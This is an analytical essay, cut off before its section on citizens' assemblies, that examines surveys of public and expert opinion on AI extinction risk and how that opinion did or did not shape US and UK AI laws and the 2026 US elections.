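Waiting to see whether AI causes a catastrophe is a poor way to judge whose forecasts of harm were more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the panel's experts, who put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, with four leading AI models, whose median was 6%. An AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026, so the models' forecasts deserve some attention. But if no such catastrophe happens by 2050, the experts will have given that outcome a 98% chance and the models 94%, so 24 years of evidence would favour the experts by a ratio of only 1.04 to 1.

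Forecasts of common harms would show much sooner which group is more accurate. Experts and a random sample of the public could both forecast the FBI's next annual total for losses in complaints that mention AI, the number of wrongful arrests based on face recognition, or the share of patients a hospital's software misdiagnoses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate scores for each kind of forecaster. The same design would work for harms. It would need many questions, so that a group could not score better just by being pessimistic in a bad year. It would also need a public sample less keen on forecasting than the panel's.

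Even a precise question can leave the cause in dispute. The panel's experts expect people with up to a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at 15 leading technology companies through 2040, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some panellists attributed the low figure to AI and others to the wider economy, so both groups could claim to have been right if the companies' hiring matches the forecast.

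The institute has begun to define several levels of severity for harms, including those from cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics and AI systems that act against their operators' wishes. An incident can reach a given level through deaths, illness or financial damage. One level is set at 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, which equates each death with $2.2 million. Scoring requires some such exchange rate, but people who agree on every forecast may still reject this one. The scale also has no obvious place for the harms that the public and experts both worry about most, such as false information and the misuse of personal data, unless someone first assigns them a dollar value.

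## What people mean when they say AI could end humanity

Evidence of how people see the risk of human extinction from AI comes mostly from surveys, which seem to contradict one another. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A few months earlier, the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

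The fear looks even less common in other polls. In April 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities asked Americans to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, and about 4% picked AI. When YouGov let people pick up to three causes in August 2025, 16% included AI.

| Subject of the question | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 73% |
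| Extinction from AI is likely | Jain, June 2026 | 27% |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |
| AI is one of the voter's two top issues | Jain, June 2026 | 6% |
| AI is the likeliest cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% |

Someone could quote the first row to argue that Americans are terrified, or the last two to argue that they don't care. All five figures could be accurate, because they measure different things.

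### Concern

Rethink Priorities points out that people who say they are concerned about extinction may mean that they think it is likely, that they think it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone could honestly answer "very concerned" and still rarely think about it. Rethink Priorities therefore asked separately how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, and 72% said only a little or not at all.

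The exact wording also matters. Quinnipiac University's question was about whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival. In another 2026 survey, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. AI is a technology, so if the two questions measured the same thing, YouGov's figure should have been at least as high as Quinnipiac's, but it was lower. Quinnipiac polled soon after the AI agent break-ins and the public warnings from AI insiders, which may explain some of the difference. But it is also easier to be concerned about a possible threat than about something that will end the human race.

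YouGov has asked several times how concerned people are that AI could end the human race. In 2023, 46% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned. YouGov worried that its first poll had biased the answers, because it mentioned other people's fears about AI beforehand and did not let respondents say that AI could never end humanity. It fixed both problems in a second poll and got almost the same result. By late 2024 the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs, and YouGov (2025) reported that it had risen again since March of that year. Because concern has fallen before, the high figure from September 2026 may not last.

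In another September poll, reported for Reuters by Lange (2026) in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. The question differed from Quinnipiac's, and serious harm could mean mass unemployment or a flood of fake videos, so the matching 73% is a coincidence and does not confirm Quinnipiac's figure.

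Fear of losing control of AI also covers harms smaller than extinction. Most Americans in the CBS News poll feared harm from AI models acting on their own, but that harm could be as limited as an agent emptying someone's bank account.

### Likelihood

Questions about likelihood avoid some of this ambiguity, but the answers depend on the period the question covers. Rethink Priorities found that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so within 50. A YouGov poll from about the same time set no deadline, and 44% called extinction from AI somewhat or very likely. The answer options differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but someone answering a question without a deadline may be thinking centuries ahead.

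People might also hide an opinion that could make them look foolish, or exaggerate one that seems sophisticated. To check, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, fairly close to the 9% who said so themselves. This suggests people were not hiding or exaggerating their views much, though they may just be bad at guessing what others think.

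Comparisons with other dangers show how people rank the dangers, not how likely they think each one is. Someone who gives nuclear war a 30% chance of ending humanity and AI a 20% chance will name nuclear war, and so will someone who gives AI no chance. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 22% an asteroid. AI came fifth at 16%, just ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis. That is well above the roughly 3% who chose a zombie apocalypse and 2% who chose an alien invasion, figures that give a rough idea of how many people were joking or not paying attention.

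Respondents could also pick only three dangers from such a list, so picking one left fewer choices for the others. Among Democrats, 56% chose climate change and 12% chose AI, compared with 12% and 18% of Republicans. Republicans may fear AI no more than Democrats do, but have picked it more often because fewer of them used a choice on climate change.

### Priority

In Jain's figures, believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to make almost no difference to whether a voter names AI as a top issue. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% of voters who did both, or roughly 7% of those who thought extinction was likely. Among everyone else, about 5% named AI as a top issue. Because the figures are rounded, the rates for the two groups could easily be the same.

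There are sensible reasons for this, even though it looks absurd. A voter who can't pay the rent this month may want Congress to deal with housing before a disaster that could be 60 years away. Another may think that no politician could prevent extinction from AI, or that candidates offer no real choice on it.

Jain argues that the danger will stay theoretical to voters until they see AI affect their own lives, and compares it to abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, polls showed that ending the right to abortion was unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans. In the magazine's poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most common. If Jain is right, the 6% is a poor guide to how voters would react to a serious accident.

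Philip Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that campaigns warning of extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect such a disaster to their own lives. Warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. Rethink Priorities' data fit this account, since people's daily worry about AI was more closely related to expecting net harm from it than to expecting it to cause extinction.

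### Researchers' probabilities

Experts' answers show the same apparent contradiction. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They asked everyone to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Most respondents also answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

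| Outcome | Median | Gave it at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The third row is a special case of the second, so it can't be more probable, yet its median is twice as high. A small shift in opinion can double the median because many researchers gave round numbers such as 5% and 10%. The share who gave at least 10% differed by only four points between the two questions. Different people answered each question, so a gap that small could be due to chance.

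Most of these researchers (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The mean estimate for such an outcome was 9%, well above the median, because a minority gave very high numbers.

Other surveys have produced lower figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of AI researchers in which the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. The tournament forecasts covered only extinction, not the broader "disempowerment", and only the period up to 2100, so they should be lower.

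### One greatest worry

Only about 3% of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues named existential risk as their greatest worry, or at most 12% counting related answers. It might seem that the researchers in one of the two surveys can't have meant what they said.

But the survey by Grace and colleagues alone contains both results. Some participants also rated how much concern each of 11 possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. False information ranked first, with 86% thinking it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh. These researchers came from the same pool as those who gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 5% or 10%.

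A computer vision researcher could therefore give human extinction from AI a 5% chance and still name fake videos as her greatest worry, because she thinks extinction is unlikely and has already seen fake videos. With the same views, she would count as one of the worried researchers in the first survey and one of the unworried 97% in the second.

The two results are compatible, but they leave unclear how literally to take the researcher's 5%. If she meant a 5% chance of extinction, that would amount to about 400 million expected deaths (5% of 8 billion people), and few other dangers would rank as high by that measure. Perhaps she gives more weight to harms that are already happening, as many people do. Or perhaps "5%" was her way of saying "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", and she would just as readily have written 1%. Neither survey can distinguish between these explanations.

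### The dispute over asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities, and they direct this objection mainly at the survey by Grace and colleagues. They add that the survey did not let researchers describe the risks in their own terms, and that the organization behind it, AI Impacts, focuses on existential risk.

Katja Grace had already answered many critics of the survey in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Most of her answers concern who took part:

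- About 15% of the researchers she contacted responded. She puts the rate for O'Donovan's survey at 4%, apparently by counting only the answers that the team analysed.
- The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so people who feared extinction had no obvious reason to be keener to respond.
- Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if all who left had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%.
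- Researchers who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave extinction or disempowerment a median of 5%.

The last point is the most persuasive, because people who have hardly thought about a subject are unlikely to have joined a survey to campaign about it. Together, these answers make it hard to believe that a few activists produced the result. But they don't answer O'Donovan and colleagues' main objection, because even a perfect sample of researchers could still be guessing.

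Grace accepts that the experts are guessing. She calls their numbers rough estimates and says their predictions are often inconsistent when a question is worded differently. But she argues that the guesses are useful, because people used to say that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false. Governments also have to guess, because a decision to speed up or restrict AI depends on some view of how dangerous it is, even if nobody writes down a number.

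One experiment is harder for Grace to dismiss. Researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than when people gave percentages. A similar change would turn an estimate of 5% into about 1 in 20 million. Grace replies that, to her knowledge, this has happened only once, and that someone who meant a tiny number would have written 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about AI's effects give similar or slightly higher numbers, although they have had more time to compare the risk with other rare events. Her reply is reasonable, but it would be easy to test by asking AI researchers for estimates in the "1 in X" format.

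O'Donovan and colleagues exaggerate when they say that the survey by Grace and colleagues sheds very little light on disagreement among researchers. In that survey, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance and 42% gave it less. O'Donovan and colleagues can't show this disagreement with their open question, because they asked only about each researcher's greatest worry. Grace's survey is better evidence that many researchers take extinction seriously, and O'Donovan's is better evidence that few consider it the main problem.

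### Serious opinions or quick answers

The public's answers may be even rougher than the researchers' 5%. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that polls on such an unfamiliar topic could collect "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot because someone has asked. More than half of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed thought that misunderstandings of AI research accounted for people's concerns about future AI risks to a large extent or almost entirely.

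A Yahoo and YouGov poll in October 2025 gives this suspicion some support. Android Central (2025) reported that most of the 1,770 respondents expected AI to destroy humanity one day, while 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least a tenth must have given both answers. The two are not strictly contradictory, since an AI less intelligent than people could still help a terrorist make a virus. But some respondents probably agreed with whichever statement they were shown.

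People's broader opinions about AI, however, are fairly stable. Some people answered both of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's 2026 surveys, about four months apart. Their two answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64 (1 would be a perfect match). Their reports of how often they used AI, which should be much easier to give, had a correlation of 0.66. Annenberg did not ask about extinction, and answers about that could be less stable.

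People who know more about AI do not seem less worried about extinction either. In the late 2024 poll reported by MarketingProfs, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, about the same as the public. This is further evidence against the deficit model, though respondents in the first poll rated their own knowledge of AI.

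The public could be right to be concerned even if extinction is unlikely. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) argues that people need less evidence to take a danger seriously when the possible harm is greater. The essay replies to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and discuss the risks AI poses today. Homeowners follow the same rule when they insure against a fire that will probably never happen. By this standard, the 73% who told Quinnipiac that they were concerned are no more alarmist than the 58% of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

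The 27% who think extinction is *likely* seem to disagree with most experts. The public's concern is therefore better evidence that people want caution than that they expect extinction. When Quinnipiac gave respondents four options on the pace of AI development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

### Extinction stories and present harms

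Some critics object more to the attention the numbers attract than to the numbers themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes their view that speculation about extinction distracts society from the harms AI already causes, including discrimination and violations of privacy and labour rights.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

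In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to cause various harms or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi then realized that participants might confuse likelihood with impact when answering, which is also a problem in polls about "concern". They asked about the two separately in the second experiment, and about capability, likelihood and impact in the third.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Participants still thought present harms were more likely. It is less clear how the headlines affected their ratings of the impact of those harms. In the second experiment, the average rating fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which supports the critics, although the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third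 and largest experiment, it rose by 0.11 points, which could be chance, but the result makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

Reading about extinction probably doesn't make people much less worried about present harms, though the paper's title slightly overstates its mixed results. The experiments also measured opinions after people had read only a few headlines, so they didn't test the effect of years of news coverage.

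Participants seem to have found extinction hard to judge. In the third experiment, they rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about the same as that of present harms such as bias and misinformation. Few people can believe that the end of humanity would be no worse than these harms. Participants may have let their doubts about whether extinction would happen lower their ratings of how bad it would be, or they may have given every serious harm a high score.

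These experiments did not test the critics' larger claim, that attention to extinction leaves institutions with less time and money for other AI problems. A person can worry about extinction and biased hiring software at the same time, but a parliamentary committee that spends its only AI hearing of the year on extinction has no hearing left for hiring software. To test the claim, researchers would have to track hearings, research budgets and laws.

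## How the difference has affected laws and elections

Five weeks before the November 2026 elections, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was too fast. Support for rules was broader. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% backed independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

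These supporters do not all have the same danger in mind. One may be thinking of her electricity bill and another of human extinction.

### Agreement and influence

A law can match public opinion without resulting from it. Legislators who pass a popular rule may have listened to voters, or to specialists or companies that happened to want the same thing. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed US policies with surveys about them. After accounting for the views of rich people and interest groups, they found almost no connection between average citizens' views and which proposals succeeded. Other researchers replied that middle-income and rich Americans had agreed on about 90% of the proposals. Average citizens therefore often got what they wanted, but it is hard to tell whether their views influenced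 the outcome.

Better evidence of influence would be a binding public vote, a politician changing position as opinion shifts, or a record of who asked for a particular clause.

### Data centres

In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for a data centre, a building full of computers that run AI and other online services. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still overturned the rezoning on 3 November. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counted 47 local measures on data centres that day, in 10 states. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Most news reports counted 41 measures, of which the industry lost 40.

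Voters' main concerns about data centers were local. They included electricity prices and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*), as well as pollution, which Black environmental organizers had campaigned about for years (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Pew Research Center did not include these concerns among the seven harms it asked experts about, so its survey can't show whether experts share them.

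Voters made the decision themselves in most of these places, so public opinion clearly mattered. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing data centre permits six weeks before losing the election to an opponent who wanted a temporary ban. He may have been responding to voters, though nobody has published evidence of his reasons.

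Places that hold such votes usually have a dispute already, so their residents may be more hostile to data centres than other Americans, but the difference may be small. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and the rest were neutral. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed, close to the 73% in the local votes.

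It is less clear whether people were voting about AI. Lundry thinks they were voting about their bills. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thinks wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw the data centres (Adam Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). In focus groups run by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, some participants wondered whether the centres would expand surveillance. Few of the doubters were persuaded when told that the centres supported GPS navigation and Netflix. They replied that those services already worked.

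Restrictions were popular even when the measure did not use the words "data center", though the words may have added some votes. Restrictions won an average of 76% of the vote in the 38 measures that used the words and 64% in the nine that did not. This comparison is a weak test of the wording's effect. Those nine include the industry's only victory, in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected an extra review of large industrial projects. If the averages count every measure equally, leaving out Harwood raises the 64% to about 69%.

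These local votes could affect AI far beyond the towns that held them. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, cites a warning from Goldman Sachs that moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned US data centre capacity. Anger about electricity bills may slow AI more than laws written to make it safe.

### Catastrophic risk in California

Specialists were much more involved in California's laws on catastrophic risk. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to test these models for dangerous abilities and keep a way to shut them down. Developers who neglected these duties could have faced legal action if a model caused a disaster. The Center for AI Safety, a research organization concerned with the risk of human extinction, helped sponsor the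 bill, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford.

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 each had polls to cite. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that between 59% and 70% of Californians supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28% in favour and 46% against. The Chamber told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency, that small startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars, and that companies might leave California. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill and were judging it by the description they were given.

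Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings. He then turned to a group of experts that included Li. Their June 2025 report recommended more openness from developers, reporting of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, contained all three, and Newsom signed it that September.

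The experts' influence on SB 53 is therefore easier to trace than the public's. Most Californians may well have approved of the new law, which may have made it safer for Newsom to sign. But public approval was not decisive, since he had vetoed SB 1047 despite favourable polls. SB 53 also requires less than the independent standards that most Americans support, because it lets each company write its own safety framework, which the company must then publish and follow.

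### Everyday decisions in Colorado

The public and experts are equally worried about bias in AI's decisions. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the subject of the Stanford deliberative poll, was meant to reduce this bias in programs that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home.

Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Legislators first postponed it, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that on 14 May the state repealed the Act and replaced it with SB 26-189, which companies must obey from January 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as moving the focus from the technology to its effects on people. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reports that a federal proposal in July still singled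 out the original Act, which the state had already repealed.

Businesses then tried to shape the details. In October the US Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado's attorney general to delay the duties until at least 12 months after the final rules appeared. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, thanks the attorney general's staff for several revisions they had already made after an earlier round of comments. This record shows that people who submitted comments had influence.

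The public favoured stricter rules than the law Colorado repealed, which did not require an AI program to pass a government test before use. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 survey of 1,202 adults by the Program for Public Consultation, described a proposal to require such tests for programs used in decisions about loans, hiring, benefits or medical cover. After reading arguments for and against, 79% of respondents were in favour, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. The respondents came from opt-in panels, so the exact figures are doubtful, but a majority that large is unlikely to be an error.

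### Federal action

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Republican governors, state attorneys general, children's safety groups and musicians had campaigned against it, fearing that it would block state laws on harm to children and the imitation of artists. A poll for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposed the ban, found voters against it by about three to one.

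Senators agreed much less than the vote suggests. A compromise had collapsed the night before, and even Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. The public also does not clearly prefer state laws. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulation. Many people might accept a ban on state laws if Congress replaced those laws with strong national rules.

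President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary system in which companies would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A Lawfare article in October described the result as a licensing system in practice, although the order rules out licensing. Most Americans would probably approve of officials checking powerful models. But in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the system, so outsiders can't tell who shaped it.

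The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people and pause the development of advanced systems to address the risks of extinction and loss of control. It has not become law. Most Americans say such threats concern them, but fewer than a third told Quinnipiac University that companies should stop developing powerful systems, even temporarily.

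### Threats and policies

The table lists these policies alongside the public's and experts' concerns. The figures for bias, jobs and impersonation are the shares who told Pew Research Center they were highly concerned.

| Threat | Public concern | Expert concern | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local costs of data centres | 76% of voters would oppose one nearby | Not among Pew's seven harms | Local bans and pauses, and a halt to permits in Texas |
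| Catastrophe caused by powerful AI | 73% concerned about human survival | Median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome | California's SB 53 and voluntary federal access to new models |
| Bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% | Colorado's Act, replaced before it took effect |
| Impersonation | 78% | 65% | Federal limits on cloned voices in automated calls, and a law against fake intimate images |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% | A disclosure rule in Connecticut |

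Job loss is the harm on which the public and experts differ most, and it has produced the least legislation. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers who announce large layoffs to disclose whether AI was involved, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Jordan Mills, 2026). The rule informs workers but doesn't protect their jobs. Experts' doubts may have weakened the case for going further, but it would also be hard to identify which layoffs AI had caused, as Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, admitted at the Newsweek event. He also admitted that nobody yet had a robust set of policies for workers.

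Congress can act quickly when a harm has obvious victims and few organized defenders, as it did with fake intimate images. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI, and gave websites 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Victims campaigned for the law, and large technology companies supported it. Some free-speech groups objected, but the House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2.

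### Why majorities often get no law

Politicians can ignore what a majority wants on an issue that decides few votes. Only 6% of voters in the June 2026 poll named AI as one of their top two issues, so a legislator who disappoints the 86% who want independent standards may lose very few votes.

Companies have more reason to persist. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in 1980 that a policy is hard to pass when its costs fall on a few organized groups and its benefits are spread across everyone else. Colorado's Act fits this pattern well. A bank that uses AI to judge loans knows what a new duty will cost and can pay a lawyer to object. An applicant whom the program wrongly rejects may never learn that a program was involved, and so may never complain to the attorney general. Data centres are the opposite case, because the people who live beside one know they are affected and can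 meet to collect signatures.

Survey support can also be weaker than it looks. In the Program for Public Consultation's survey, 69% found it convincing that testing would give federal officials too much power over AI. Since 79% favoured testing, at least 48% both supported testing and found this objection convincing. They may have weighed both sides and decided that testing was worth the risk. But a well-funded campaign against a bill would have plenty of arguments to use, as the California Chamber of Commerce's poll suggests.

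Agreement between the parties' voters may slow legislation, because a party that can't win votes by opposing the other side has less reason to spend time on a bill. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither. Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center see this as an opportunity for either party to gain by convincing people that it has the right approach.

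### The 2026 elections

Democrats tried to do this in 2026. Garekar (2026) reports in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* that Paige Cognetti's advertisement about data centres in Pennsylvania reminded voters of companies that had taken what they wanted from the state and left a mess. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for federal office or governor with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, which cost about $60 million in total. It found two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and counted generously, including attacks on candidates for their links to Elon Musk. Still, campaigns usually test a message before paying to broadcast it, so many must have expected this one to work.

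Democrats then won both houses of Congress by wide margins. They also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where their candidates had taken a hard line on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took its headline from this result. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan treats the result as support for AI guardrails. She has an interest in reading it that way because she co-authored the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced AI.

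By contrast, Buchanan's polling firm found that AI came last among the issues people said had driven their vote, at 1%. Hashim also concludes that AI did not decide votes, except in some local races and ballot measures, and Lundry calls 2026 an affordability election.

The 56% and the 1% can both be right. Suppose a nurse in Ohio pays $40 a month more for electricity and blames a new data centre. If a pollster asks what drove her vote, she will say the cost of living, but if asked how much AI and data centres mattered, she may well say they were a major factor. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) similarly suggests that AI affected votes through worries about the economy, corruption and a government that serves the rich.

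Neither poll shows that AI changed who won. The 56% may include Republicans who voted Republican as usual, and even people who want more data centres. Persily saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted on data centres, so many people must have rejected a data centre and then voted for the party they normally support. Researchers could measure any effect on the result by comparing districts that had disputes over data centres with similar districts that did not, and checking whether Democrats gained more in the districts with disputes.

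Groups on both sides of the AI debate backed candidates from both parties. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited money, at $72.3 million. Groups that want light regulation, chiefly Leading the Future, spent $27.9 million of this. Investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future. Groups that want stronger rules spent the other $44.4 million. The largest network among them, Public First, received much of its money from Anthropic, so AI companies or their leaders were funding both sides.

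Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races in which it backed a Republican. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's efforts against regulation, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. But most of the Republicans Public First backed also lost, while the Democrats it backed won. In one Florida district, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat a Republican backed by Public First. A candidate's party seems to have mattered far more than which side of the AI debate backed them.

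A third set of groups claimed to have defeated all 11 candidates they opposed. The actual number was 10, because two groups had opposed the same senator. Nine of the 10 were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

Money may have mattered more in the primaries, where voters choose between candidates of the same party. An analysis by The Intercept, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written an AI bill in New York. Bores lost. The spending may not have caused his defeat, but other legislators could see that writing an AI bill might lead to spending against them.

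The elections may matter more for their effect on future laws than as evidence about past votes. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act and requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. That would bring federal law closer to what most Americans say they want, though President Trump would have to sign the bill or Congress would have to override his veto. It would also be an odd result, since voters who were mostly worried about prices would have produced a law about catastrophic risk.

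### Britain's growth plan

The British government has responded more to experts' hopes for AI than to the public's fears. Its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) was a response to proposals by the technology investor Matt Clifford. In it, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". The government agreed to expand public computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030 and to create AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get better access to power and help with planning approval.

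The public was less enthusiastic. In the surveys that O'Donovan and colleagues compared, UK adults were about three times as likely as AI researchers to think that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. A survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024 found that 72% of the British public would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed it. The government's response promises regulation, but partly to "drive AI trust and adoption". People who want a regulator that can stop harmful products may not share that aim.

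Before it won the 2024 election, Starmer's Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. In the action plan, the government promised only to consult on legislation, and by the end of 2025 it had introduced no bill to create those rules. British voters have no equivalent of Wilmington's petition, which let residents overrule the council on a data centre. Residents near a proposed Growth Zone can object to the planning application and lobby their member of Parliament, but they can't put the decision to a binding vote.

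## Citizens' assemblies and the authority of public judgment

Since 2023, organizers in several countries have asked citizens' assemblies and similar groups what to do about AI. These groups could not make law, so governments were free to adopt, reject or ignore their conclusions. How much weight officials should have given those conclusions depends partly on what they were, and partly on an older argument about whether the public or experts should decide which risks to control.

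### Forty people in Lausanne

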